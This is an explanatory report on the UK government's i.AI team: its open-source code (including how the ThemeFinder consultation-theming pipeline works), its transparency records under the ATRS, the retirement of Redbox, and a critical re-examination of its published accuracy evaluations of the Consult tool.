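# The UK Incubator for AI's open-source code, transparency records and published evaluations

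## What i.AI is and what its published code lets outsiders check

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a UK government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. The Prime Minister's office set it up in late 2023, and it worked from the Cabinet Office at first. In January 2025, according to GOV.UK's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, the government merged it with the Central Digital and Data Office, the Geospatial Commission and the existing Government Digital Service (GDS). The merged organisation kept the GDS name and is now the UK's central digital body, with i.AI as one of its teams. i.AI had just over 60 staff in September 2026, according to its home page, *Building a Better Britain with AI*.

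It is unclear which department i.AI now belongs to. GDS was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government abolished in July 2026. DSIT's functions went to other departments, according to the official *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that some went to an enlarged business department and the brief for "digital transformation" went to the culture department. That brief is the closest match to what GDS does, so the culture department seems the probable new parent. But Civil Service World (2026), in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, treated the future home of GDS as an open question, and in late November 2026 GOV.UK still listed i.AI under DSIT. Anyone sending a freedom of information request should confirm the department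 first.

i.AI discloses its work in three forms. It puts source code on GitHub, a website where developers store and share software. It files records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It also publishes evaluations of how well some of its tools work. From the code, a reader can learn how a tool processes what officials put into it, though not who uses it or how often it gets things right. The records cover purpose, data and human oversight, mostly on the department's word. The evaluations give accuracy on particular sets of documents. Only the code allows an outsider to test something without i.AI's help.

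### The GitHub account

i.AI's account, i-dot-ai, held 25 public repositories in June 2024, at least 30 in February 2025 and 49 in late November 2025. (A repository is one project's folder of code, with the history of every change.) GitHub shows the current total at the head of the account's repository list. The total overstates the number of AI tools, since it takes in the team's website, some project templates, a list of government datasets and a program that converts American spelling to British. Still, the account was busy. All of the ten most recently changed repositories in that November count had updates from the previous ten days.

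Most of the code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. In November 2025, however, GitHub showed no licence for two of the main tools, Minute and Caddy. GitHub may simply not have recognised the licence. Without a licence, others can read the code but do not have permission to reuse it, so a council that wants to build on Minute should check for a licence file first.

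The table combines the state of the account in 2025 with the code links on i.AI's page *Building better government* in July 2026.

| Tool | Purpose | State of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Sorts responses to public consultations into themes | Public, as is ThemeFinder, the package that does its AI work |
| Lex | Searches UK legislation | Public |
| Parlex | Searches parliamentary debates and questions | No link for Parlex itself; a related tool, Parliament MCP, is public |
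| Minute | Transcribes and summarises meetings | Public in November 2025 |
| Caddy | Supports Citizens Advice advisers | Public in November 2025 |
| Redbox | Chat assistant for civil servants | Retired, with a link still up in July 2026 |
| Scout | Analyses documents on major government projects | Public in February 2025; no link in July 2026 |
| Extract | Turns old planning documents into map data | Absent from i.AI's own selection of open projects in November 2025 |

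Scout and Extract are the gaps worth investigating. i.AI was preparing Scout for wider use in July 2026, and the page had no pointer to its code by then. Extract has the widest reach of anything the team has built. More than 120 councils use it, and according to *Insights*, i.AI's blog and evaluation list, it has been available to every local planning authority in England since June 2026. Extract's absence from the selection is only weak evidence that its code is unpublished, because i.AI also left out Minute, whose code was public at the time.

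### One response on its way through ThemeFinder

Consult is the best tool to examine closely, since i.AI has published both the application and ThemeFinder, the AI package inside it. Officials upload the responses, and ThemeFinder proposes themes. The officials then select, edit or add themes before the AI assigns them to individual responses, as i.AI explains in the *Consult* repository's introductory file (the README). ThemeFinder is a chain of prompts, which are written instructions to a large language model.

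Suppose the government consults on restricting adverts for unhealthy food, and one person writes that parents can decide for themselves and that ministers should just make fruit cheaper. The transparency record that DSIT published in May 2025 describes six steps that this response would go through.

1. Question expansion: the model rewrites the short consultation question with background on the aims of the consultation, so that the question makes sense alone.
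2. Sentiment analysis: the model labels the response as for or against the proposal. This one is against.
3. Topic generation: the software puts responses with the same label into batches, and the model lists the topics in each batch. Here it might produce "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper", both of which are in DSIT's own example.
4. Condensation: the model merges duplicates from different batches, so that "parental choice" and "freedom of choice" become one topic.
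5. Refinement: the model rewords the topics so that they no longer lean for or against.
6. Mapping: the model goes back to each response, assigns it any number of topics (including none) and gives a reason.

The pipeline has changed since, and outsiders can see how in the *API reference*, where i.AI publishes ThemeFinder's functions with their source code. By March 2026 the reference included no function for question expansion or sentiment analysis. The main function, find_themes, now sends responses to the model 50 at a time in the order they come, without sorting them by stance. A new last step flags responses that contain specific evidence or detailed reasoning. Yet in June 2026 the *ThemeFinder* README still described the older pipeline, with sentiment analysis as the first stage.

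In a code comment on the condensation step, i.AI's developers write that the model decides how many themes to produce and that there is "no artificial target", but the code directly below sets a target of 30. While more than 30 themes remain, the software sends them to the model in batches of up to 75, shuffles the themes that come back and repeats the process. It stops early only if two passes in a row leave the number unchanged. The model then makes one final pass. The function doesn't fix a seed for the shuffle (a starting number that makes a random process repeatable), so two runs on the same responses can put different themes side by side and may end with different lists. None of this is improper, and officials can edit the list afterwards, but the themes they start from depend partly on the target of 30 and partly on chance, and nobody could learn that from the transparency record.

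Outsiders can also examine how the software checks the model's output. At the mapping step, it confirms that each response comes back under its own ID and records any rows the model could not process in a separate table. This catches lost or swapped responses, but not a wrong theme. The theme-finding steps run without the ID check, and find_themes discards their lists of failed rows. So a response that failed at topic generation would not affect the themes, and it would appear in the final table of failures only if it failed again at mapping.

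The ThemeFinder package alone does not fully show how Consult works. Its find_themes function runs without a pause, whereas Consult stops for officials to approve the themes and has separate code for the stages before and after. ThemeFinder also contains an optional clustering function that, by default, returns only themes above a 10 per cent significance threshold. Whether the live service uses this function matters a good deal when a small group raises a serious point in a consultation. To find out, outsiders would need to look at the pipeline code in Consult's repository.

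Readers can also see the prompts, since *Welcome to ThemeFinder*, the documentation's front page, lists the folder that contains them. They can confirm that the package they download came from the public code, because the *ThemeFinder* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, links version 0.8.2 to one exact state of the GitHub repository through a signed entry in a public log. i.AI changes the package often. piwheels' *themefinder* page lists eight releases between 23 January and 10 June 2025, from 0.2.0 to 0.6.3, so anyone checking how the software handled a past consultation needs to know which version the department ran.

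Three things remain closed to outsiders, the first of which is the language model. According to DSIT's record, Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and DSIT describes the decision-making of such models as opaque. Outsiders can read the whole prompt and still not know why the model chose one theme over another.

The consultation data is closed too. Departments share past responses with i.AI under written agreements, and some of i.AI's tests depend on them. According to *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, a guide for i.AI's developers, the tests of mapping and sentiment use sensitive data in i.AI's Amazon cloud account and work only for people with access to it. The public can therefore read those tests but can't run them, even though mapping is the step where errors matter most to the person who wrote the response.

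The README's command for setting up a consultation uploads files to i.AI's own storage by default, and i.AI refers readers to an internal guide for further instructions. A setting called AUTO_EVAL_4_1_SWEDEN_DEPLOYMENT suggests that i.AI has used GPT-4.1, hosted in Sweden, for automatic evaluation. This is a guess from the setting's name, and even if correct, it would not establish which model the live system uses for consultations today.

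An outsider can install ThemeFinder, connect it to a model they pay for and run it on responses they supply. This tests the method but not the government's service. They can report faults, but i.AI does not accept outside code while the package is changing quickly. i.AI still warns in the README against using ThemeFinder for critical purposes, even though it reports tests on 26 live consultations and the GOV.UK sign-up page *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 for a full rollout across government.

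### Reuse, and the end of Redbox

A common argument for open code in government is that one department can reuse another's work instead of starting again. Redbox is the obvious test of this because it is the most copied project in i.AI's account. By November 2025 it had 51 forks, which are separate copies under other people's accounts. One of them, *redbox-copilot*, belongs to the private company 6point6. However, making a fork takes only a couple of clicks, and most of these copies were probably never put into use.

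The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran its own version of Redbox, and its transparency record gives the availability of the open code as one reason for adopting the tool. Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, described early results from that version, and Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, recalled that the department had it working within a month. They credit joint workshops and a staff secondment as well as the code, which is a reason not to treat the case as proof that publishing code is enough. In May 2025, a minister told Parliament that Redbox's users were DBT, DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office (Clark, *Government Departments*, 2025). Only DBT had its own copy. People outside i.AI also contributed to Redbox. In *Redbox Copilot*, NHS England staff describe joining a cross-departmental team and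 working on the references in the tool's answers.

i.AI announced the end of Redbox in October 2025 and retired the code in December. More than 6,000 officials had used it, for 150,000 chats. By i.AI's account, departments now had Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and the team wanted to work on projects that helped the public more directly. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* adds that the government had already bought Microsoft packages with similar tools in them, and that Redbox's developers moved to other i.AI tools and to a chatbot for the GOV.UK app.

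Officials on i.AI's own service had to move to commercial products. The business department kept running its version, which by then differed greatly from the original and included a tool for checking ministerial submissions and another for company intelligence. The team renamed it DBT Assist. Anyone else with a copy of Redbox may keep using it, since the MIT licence does not lapse when a project ends, but they are now responsible for its security. This matters because early versions had an unsecured internal interface that was safe only on a private network.

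More of i.AI's code may now be in the same position. *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reported a letter in which the minister Ian Murray listed Parlex, Caddy and Medguard (a support tool for pharmacists) as closed pilots, alongside Redbox. Murray said they were closed because widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. But i.AI's website still claimed over 700 active users for Parlex in July 2026, and its home page still included Caddy and Medguard in September. Before relying on Caddy's code, readers can check the date of its last change.

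*Building Local Transcribe for local government* (MHCLG, 2026) describes how the housing ministry is turning Minute into a service that drafts case notes for council housing officers, following a pilot of Minute in 22 councils. The ministry hopes for around 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. This reuse is weaker evidence about the effect of open code than the Redbox case, because the ministry is working in partnership with i.AI and the two teams could have shared the software privately.

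### Whether AI has made open code too risky

In 2026 a new objection to publishing government code was that it might help attackers, because AI models had become good at finding flaws in software. Around the start of May, NHS England began making most of its public repositories private, citing models such as Anthropic's Mythos (OECD, *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears*, 2026). Estimates of the number of repositories made private ranged from nearly 200 to over 850.

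National policy did not follow, as GDS and DSIT kept openness as the default in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, issued on 14 May. They concede that source code can save an attacker time, and that AI may help it save more, but argue that the danger comes mainly from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs. Attackers can probe a running service without seeing its code, and making a repository private does not remove copies that people have already taken. A team may still close code if it can describe a specific and credible route to harm, and it must review that decision periodically.

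The argument is sound for maintained code, but the guidance is weakly enforced. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, support it strongly but point out that enforcement across government is inconsistent and that NHS England has a lot of independence. They also argue that closing code gains little time, because freely downloadable models now trail the best closed ones at hacking tasks by only four or five months. The same short gap means that many more people will soon be able to scan public code for flaws. This would add to the work of whoever has to fix them, and i.AI had 49 repositories for about 60 staff.

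i.AI does not appear to have copied NHS England. ThemeFinder's repository was public in June 2026, after the guidance came out, and i.AI was still linking to the code of Consult, Lex and Redbox in July. Scout's missing link is the one loose end, and nothing connects it to the security argument. The team had archived several old experiments by February 2025, well before the dispute. Archiving leaves code visible but frozen, and it is what GDS now asks for when nobody maintains a repository. Redbox has met that description since December 2025. GitHub puts a notice at the top of any archived repository, so a visitor to the Redbox page can see at once whether i.AI has followed its own parent body's rule.

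## What i.AI's transparency records say and leave out

Outsiders need a tool's transparency record to find out who uses it, what they use it for and which official is responsible for it. GDS publishes these records in a repository on GOV.UK. DSIT filed records for at least three of i.AI's tools: Redbox (28 April 2025), Consult (14 May 2025) and Parlex (16 December 2025).

### What goes into a record

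The ATRS template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2 has more than 40 fields and is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. The table follows the UK government's official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

| Part of the record | What the public body fills in |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Name, short description, web page, contact email |
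| Tier 2: owner | Department, team, job title of the accountable official, suppliers and their role |
| Tier 2: rationale | Scope, benefits, the previous process, alternatives considered |
| Tier 2: decisions | How the output feeds into decisions, how often staff use the tool, human review, training, appeals |
| Tier 2: tool and models | Architecture, phase of development, model version, inputs, outputs, performance |
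| Tier 2: data | Sources, sensitive attributes, gaps, sharing agreements, access and storage |
| Tier 2: risks | Impact assessments (a link or a summary), risks and what the team does about them |

All of this is i.AI's own description of its tools. The guidance estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once a team has the information. The ATRS team then checks that the language is clear and that every applicable field is filled in, which the guidance distinguishes from assurance of the tool itself. Public bodies also choose their own performance measures. They should review each record every few months, and GOV.UK archives old versions, so outsiders can see what has changed.

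### Who has to file one

The Cabinet Office launched the standard on 29 November 2021, as Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021) records. At first the government only recommended it, and take-up was poor. In March 2024 the Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) noted that a recent Cabinet Office record, on a tool for reviewing digital files, was the first that any public body had published since 2022.

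The government made the standard compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024, but did not publish the rules on which tools were covered until 17 December 2024, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*. The duty comes from that policy, not from an Act of Parliament. It applies to departments and to the agencies and other arm's-length bodies that deal with the public. i.AI is not exempt on organisational grounds, because the Cabinet Office and DSIT were both in the first group of departments to comply.

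A department must file a record for a tool it uses if the tool has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the general public. A tool can meet the first test even if it only assists a human decision or processes something people have sent in, such as a complaint or a consultation response. Models that support general policy analysis usually don't need a record. The duty starts when a tool enters its beta or pilot phase. When a department retires a tool, it should change the phase on the record to "Retired".

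Enforcement is light. Teams seeking approval for higher-risk digital spending must explain how they are meeting the requirement to publish records, but according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), answering "no" does not mean automatic rejection.

### Which of i.AI's tools needed a record

Consult clearly fell within the policy's scope. The policy's annex lists a nearly identical example of a tool in scope, software that summarises consultation submissions for people who then take decisions.

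Redbox probably did not need a transparency record. The annex excludes chatbots used only for internal purposes and officials' ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, and Redbox was close to both. However, DSIT's *Redbox* lists "grant evaluations" among the documents officials had uploaded. If some of these were assessments of applications, Redbox was assisting decisions about people outside government and may have needed a record. Parlex's record looks voluntary, because the tool helps officials search material that Parliament has already published. A record for Lex, which searches legislation, would presumably be voluntary too.

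The policy works badly for tools that i.AI builds for other organisations, because the duty to file a record falls on the bodies that use a tool, and only central government has to comply. Extract is used by councils, which don't have to file, and i.AI and the housing ministry could argue that they only supply it. But an old planning document can affect what an owner may do with a building, so a mistake by Extract could matter to a planning application. The annex treats a similar tool as in scope when a department uses it to read paper application forms. The same problem arises with Minute, whose summaries could end up in a council's case notes, and with Caddy, whose users work for a charity.

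A record for Extract would be especially useful because its code has been closed. The UK government's roadmap page about i.AI gives the end of 2026 as the date for opening the code, which also explains why i.AI left Extract out of its selection of open projects.

Readers checking whether Minute, Caddy, Extract or Lex has a record can search the repository by the tool's name and then by the partner organisation, starting with the housing ministry for Extract and Minute. Searching only for DSIT can miss records filed by other departments, such as the business department's record for its version of Redbox.

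### Checking the Consult record

In the *Consult* record, DSIT gives the tool's phase as "Pre-deployment" and describes a limited number of test users helping with user research. This was already out of date at publication. According to the UK government's roadmap, i.AI had first tested Consult on a live consultation, from the Scottish Government, three months earlier, in February 2025. The roadmap also describes Consult as having been "in pilot", the stage at which a record becomes compulsory, while it supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments.

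The most likely explanation is that i.AI drafted the record before the live tests and then waited for clearance. The latest date in the text is November 2024, when the team finished comparing the tool with human reviewers. That delay is easier to excuse than the lack of updates after publication. The guidance asks for a review every few months, but a copy of the page from 7 May 2026, almost a year after publication, still had no updates. Someone who answered a government consultation in that year and looked up the record would have wrongly concluded that Consult was not yet in use on real responses.

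The stated phase also affects whether the record should have been public at all. In 2024, the guidance said that records for tools in pre-deployment would stay internal. The December 2024 policy then invited teams to submit records for earlier stages if they wished, without saying what would happen to them. Because the stated phase was wrong, DSIT was meeting a requirement late and inaccurately, rather than volunteering information early.

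DSIT's two statements about the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which covers the privacy risks of processing personal data, are harder to reconcile. Under data storage, i.AI writes that it is only a "data processor", meaning that it handles data on another body's behalf. It says DSIT's data protection team told it that this made the DPIA the responsibility of the "data controllers", the departments that run the consultations. Under impact assessments, the entry is "Data Protection Impact Assessment - Completed", followed by a reminder that each department must do its own.

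Both can be true if i.AI or DSIT completed one assessment for developing and testing the tool, and each department then does another for its own consultation. That is the most natural reading, but the record gives no date, link or summary for the completed DPIA, although the guidance asks for a link or a summary. Freedom of information requests could settle the question. One would go to i.AI's current department for the completed DPIA and another to the department that ran a given consultation for its own, because neither document is a substitute for the other.

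In the entry on personal data, DSIT states that the historic consultation data contains none. This may be correct for the old responses that i.AI uses in testing, if departments removed names and other details first. The same can't be assumed of live responses, in which people often write about their health, family or work. i.AI also describes itself as a data processor, which makes sense only if there is personal data to process.

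Elsewhere in the record, DSIT is more candid than it had to be. It acknowledges unresolved "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. It also warns that the model could reflect or amplify bias where a consultation touches on race or gender. Both concerns are well founded, but DSIT's only update on the legal one is that i.AI was working with lawyers and departments. After 38 live consultations, the record still doesn't show what they decided.

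The record also doesn't list the consultations that used Consult. The ATRS uses one record per tool and has no field for listing each use. A person who wants to know whether Consult sorted their response has to check the consultation's privacy notice or final report, or ask the department.

### How the three records compare

| | Redbox | Consult | Parlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
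| Record compulsory? | Probably not | Yes, once in pilot | Probably not |
| Phase given | Beta/Pilot | Pre-deployment | Beta/Pilot |
| Users given | About 2,000 officials | A few testers | About 400 officials |
| Performance | Passed i.AI's testing | Method and figures | Evaluation under way |
| DPIA | Signed off by DSIT's data protection officer | "Completed", with more to come from departments | Full DPIA by the Cabinet Office; DSIT thought one unnecessary |

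Consult has by far the best performance entry. i.AI describes who labelled the responses, how many they labelled and how it decided on the right answers, and it includes a result where human reviewers did better than the AI. For Redbox, DSIT writes only that the tool "passed testing by the i.AI team", and doesn't describe the test or what would have counted as failing. DSIT's stated reason is that Redbox was meant to give officials access to commercial models, not to rank them.

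That reason is partly convincing. A general chat assistant has no single task to score it on, and Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, writes that testing language models is especially hard for public bodies without a set of questions with good answers. Still, DSIT could have described the test it did run. It could also have published the users' ratings, since officials could give each answer one to five stars and the developers reviewed the results every month.

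The lack of published results is harder to excuse for Parlex. In the performance entry of *Parlex*, DSIT states that user research and evaluation are in progress. But it also lists "regular evaluation of search accuracy using test queries" among the safeguards against missed or irrelevant results. Either i.AI was already running those tests and had results to publish, or the safeguard was only a plan.

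The published Parlex record also seems to contain a leftover drafting note. In the risks section, someone wonders whether the team could ask a language model to interpret users' queries, and adds that this might introduce more bias. It's a small slip, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely before publication.

The Redbox record contains a more serious inconsistency. In it, DSIT states that nobody, including administrators, can access the data users enter. But it also describes developers reviewing rated responses each month, and lists the types of document officials had uploaded. The team may have stored responses separately from inputs, or learned about the documents from users. DSIT doesn't explain, which matters because Redbox accepted material up to "official sensitive".

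In all three records, DSIT answers "No" to the question about external suppliers. Yet Consult and Parlex run on the same OpenAI model, and Redbox offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The answer is defensible if the question is about who built the application, since i.AI did that itself. But under the guidance, teams should also describe suppliers further down the chain, including a company that provides only the model. A researcher who used this field to measure the government's dependence on AI companies would miss all three tools, even though the model names appear a few fields later.

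DSIT does not appear to have withheld any of the missing information under an exemption. The policy allows departments to withhold information on the same grounds as freedom of information law, and recommends that they mark the field "EXEMPT" and give a reason. DSIT did not mark any field this way in the three records.

The Redbox record is also out of date. i.AI retired Redbox in December 2025, but on 7 February 2026 the record still gave its phase as "Beta/Pilot". The Parlex record may be out of date too and needs checking, because a minister has called Parlex a closed pilot.

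### What ministers told Parliament

On 15 January 2024 an MP asked whether the Cabinet Office would complete a transparency record for Redbox. Burghart (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the tool was still in alpha, an early test phase, and that the government would "consider" a record after evaluating it. Six days later Burghart (2024), in *Ministers' Private Offices*, told Parliament that the first testers were in Burghart's own private office and those of the Cabinet Secretary and the civil service's chief operating officer.

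A second question, in March, covered all ten of i.AI's pilots. This time Burghart made a firmer commitment, to complete records for projects that moved past alpha. i.AI's first record, for Redbox, came out nearly 14 months later, by which time the tool had about 2,000 users.

This commitment went further than the later scope policy because it had no exception for internal tools. A minister had therefore promised Parliament the Redbox record, even though the policy probably didn't require it. The minister belonged to the previous government, and the promise concerned the pilots of March 2024, so it doesn't apply to Extract, which i.AI developed later. For any of the original ten pilots that got past alpha, the promise is a stricter test than the policy, and it is fair to hold i.AI to it.

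### What reviewers have made of the standard

No outside reviewer appears to have examined i.AI's records in particular. Reviewers have assessed the ATRS, or openness about AI across government, and their harshest criticism predates all three of i.AI's records.

The Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, published *Use of AI in Government* on 26 March 2025. It concluded that slow progress on transparency and on standards for AI was jeopardising public trust. The Committee had found only 33 transparency records, according to CADE's *UK government’s AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*. Computer Weekly contrasted the poor take-up with the government's hundreds of AI-related contracts. The Committee asked DSIT to report within six months on how well departments were complying.

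In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government accepted the recommendation and set a target for departments to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. DSIT sent its follow-up on 18 November, and the Committee published it on 1 December as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2025).

The UK government says on its transparency roadmap page that departments met the target, but it overstates the result by calling it a "full picture" of algorithms in central government services. Departments drew up their own lists of tools, and the target left out arm's-length bodies and any tools that departments identified after March 2025. A record published on GOV.UK can also misdescribe a tool, as the Consult record does.

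Official totals have been confusing. GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records on 8 May 2025, and in July Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament there were over 70. In November Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put the number published to date at "over 36", although records had not disappeared. The figure may come from the GDS post, which mentions 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. Those 36 were only the latest batch. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 by April 2026.

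The Committee's complaint about numbers is therefore much weaker now. It is less clear whether the records do any good. The government promised in the Treasury Minutes to evaluate their effect on public trust and to include this work in its digital roadmap. According to the roadmap's entry for March 2026, GDS analysed published records to see how well they increase understanding and trust, and this provided "insights". The entry contains no findings, and GDS does not appear to have published the study separately. The method is also odd, because an analysis of the records might show whether they are clear, but GDS would have to ask people whether reading them increased their trust in the government.

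This matters because the government relies heavily on the standard. Lloyd told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the ATRS is the main way the public is informed about the use of data in AI systems. Seven months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them and their rights. That finding covers businesses as well as public bodies, so it is only indirect evidence about the ATRS. The same month, the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable.

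GDS gets outside advice from its own Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026. At its second meeting, on 3 June, the panel spent significant time on the ATRS and on how the government tells people about its AI tools, but GDS's summary (2026) records no conclusion. Tennison, who chairs the panel, says it is not a governance body and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Under GDS's terms of reference, ministers do not have to follow the panel's advice. The panel's final report, which Tennison describes as independent, is due at the end of its first term.

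## How to read i.AI's published evaluations

i.AI's evaluation policy is *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), a post by its impact and evaluation lead. The team tracks six things for every tool: time saved, quality compared with a person doing the same task, user satisfaction, running costs, usage and the size of the potential benefit. Its methods get stricter as a tool matures. In the earliest stages i.AI tests the accuracy of the outputs, and in alpha it adds interviews and surveys. In beta it aims for randomised controlled trials or near equivalents, which compare people who have the tool with similar people who don't.

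i.AI's website listed five evaluations in September 2026, according to its *Site Map*, and none of them is a trial of that kind. The team has evidently tried to run some, because it complains in the policy that people in control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to get at the tool. It gives openness with the public as one reason for evaluating, but doesn't promise to publish every result.

| Evaluation | Design | Main result |
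|---|---|---|
| Consult: Scottish Government, March 2025 | Over 2,000 responses to six questions; one reviewer corrected the AI's labels on each answer | Mean F1 of 0.76; 60% of answers unchanged |
| Consult: Independent Water Commission, April 2025 | A sample of responses; two groups of reviewers | F1 of 0.79 and 0.82, against 0.74 between the groups |
| Consult: Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), August 2025 | 87,738 answers; 125 reviewers in two phases | F1 of 0.816, against 0.710 between reviewers |
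| Consult: DSIT's digital inclusion plan, September 2025 | 800 responses; the policy team's experience | Quicker first themes, but staff still had to read everything |
| Extract, May 2026 | 413 planning documents compared with existing digital records | About two-thirds of drafts need only minor edits |

### The Scottish evaluation

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how i.AI tested Consult on responses to a Scottish Government public consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four Scottish officials revised the AI's proposed themes until they were happy with a list of 10 to 18 for each question. Consult then assigned themes to every answer. Six reviewers divided the answers between them, read each one beside the themes Consult had assigned, and changed any they disagreed with.

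The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of answers and spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. When they made changes, they added themes (1,671 times) more often than they removed them (763 times), so Consult's typical error was to miss something a person had said.

i.AI argues that policy officials care more about the ranking of themes than exact counts, and that the corrections had "negligible impact" on the rankings. That is too generous. The average theme moved by about one place, but in four of the six questions one theme moved by four or five. i.AI illustrates the point with Question 2, chosen because it has the fewest themes, and this was also the question with the least movement. Even there, the two most common themes swapped places. Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the reviewers' corrections put B first with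 329 and A second with 250. i.AI describes the top three as unchanged, which is true of the set but not of the order.

Consult was worst at identifying answers that didn't fit the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". This is probably the worst kind of mistake for respondents, because Consult had labelled people who gave a reason as having given none.

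The reviewers' explanations make this slightly less serious. Some had used "Other" for answers that were simply negative, or had forgotten that a suitable theme existed. They also thought that most of the missing themes had been in the AI's original long list. Part of the problem was therefore how the AI and the officials shortened that list. i.AI also reported that the officials found this stage exhausting, and concluded that it would not be sustainable for future consultations.

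### Recomputing the F1 score

An F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that the reviewer kept, and recall is the share of the reviewer's final labels that the AI had found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks an answer has themes A and C and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

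Readers can check the arithmetic for Question 2, because i.AI published how often each theme was used, added and removed. Consult made 960 assignments. The reviewers removed 148 of them, leaving 812, and added 216, for a total of 1,028. Precision is therefore 812 ÷ 960, or 0.85, and recall is 812 ÷ 1,028, or 0.79. The pooled F1 score is 0.82.

The pooled score for Question 2 is higher than the published 0.76 for two main reasons. The published score covers all six questions, and Consult did particularly well on Question 2. i.AI also scored each answer separately and averaged the results, whereas the pooled score counts every label equally. Suppose Consult gets all four themes right in one long answer and picks the wrong theme for a short one. The average of the two scores is 0.5, but the pooled score is 0.8. i.AI's method is better for a consultation because it gives someone who wrote one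 sentence the same weight as someone who wrote a page.

The same tables show that Consult's recall was much lower for some of the less common themes, which neither score shows. The reviewers found theme F in 71 answers, and Consult missed 29 of them. For theme J, the rarest, it missed five out of ten. These are small numbers from one question, but a group with an unusual concern would want to know about them. i.AI could publish the equivalent table for every question with little extra work.

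### How independent the reviewers were

The reviewers saw Consult's labels before giving their own. People tend to stick with a suggestion they have already seen (anchoring), and this design counts every label left unchanged as agreement. The 0.76 is therefore best read as the rate at which officials accepted the AI's labels. Agreement could have been much lower if they had labelled from scratch.

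i.AI's nearest answer to this is that reviewers spent longer on longer answers, so they were paying attention. The timings do support that. Answers that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which is time enough to read them, though not to weigh them carefully against a list of up to 18 themes.

Each answer also had only one reviewer, so there was no way to tell an AI error from a difference of opinion. Makinson and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that theme mapping is subjective and that people would not score 1.0 against each other either. They cite an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers scored 0.81, which they call "only slightly higher" than Consult's 0.76. But the earlier score came from different material, and the confidence intervals (0.78 to 0.83 for the people, 0.75 to 0.77 for Consult) don't overlap. Taken at face value, the comparison shows Consult doing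 worse than a person.

That earlier evaluation is probably the one DSIT summarised in its transparency record, *Consult*, since the two human labellers agreed 62 per cent of the time in both accounts. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser, the "supervisor", gave what they thought were the correct answers. The advisers seem to have chosen themes themselves instead of editing the AI's, which makes this a fairer test than the Scottish one.

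It is also the least favourable to the AI, which matched the supervisor's themes 62 per cent of the time, against 70 to 73 per cent for the advisers. DSIT says these percentages understate performance because they give no credit for partial matches, but the advisers were scored the same way, so this doesn't explain the gap. On the easier task of judging whether a response was for or against the proposal, the AI was about as good as the advisers.

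i.AI ran all of these tests on its own products, so it chose the measures, the examples and the headline. The choice of Question 2 shows how that can matter. However, i.AI published enough detail for outsiders to find the problem.

### What the later Consult evaluations fixed

i.AI promised to use two reviewers per response in future, and it did so for the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry in England and Wales. This produced a human benchmark from the same consultation. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. On that basis the government described the tool as at least as accurate as people.

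The press release also compares Consult's 83 per cent agreement with "one or both" groups to the groups' 55 per cent agreement with each other. This favours Consult, which had two chances to match where the groups had only one. The fair comparison uses the figures in *Insights*, where i.AI reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of responses, which is still higher than 55 per cent.

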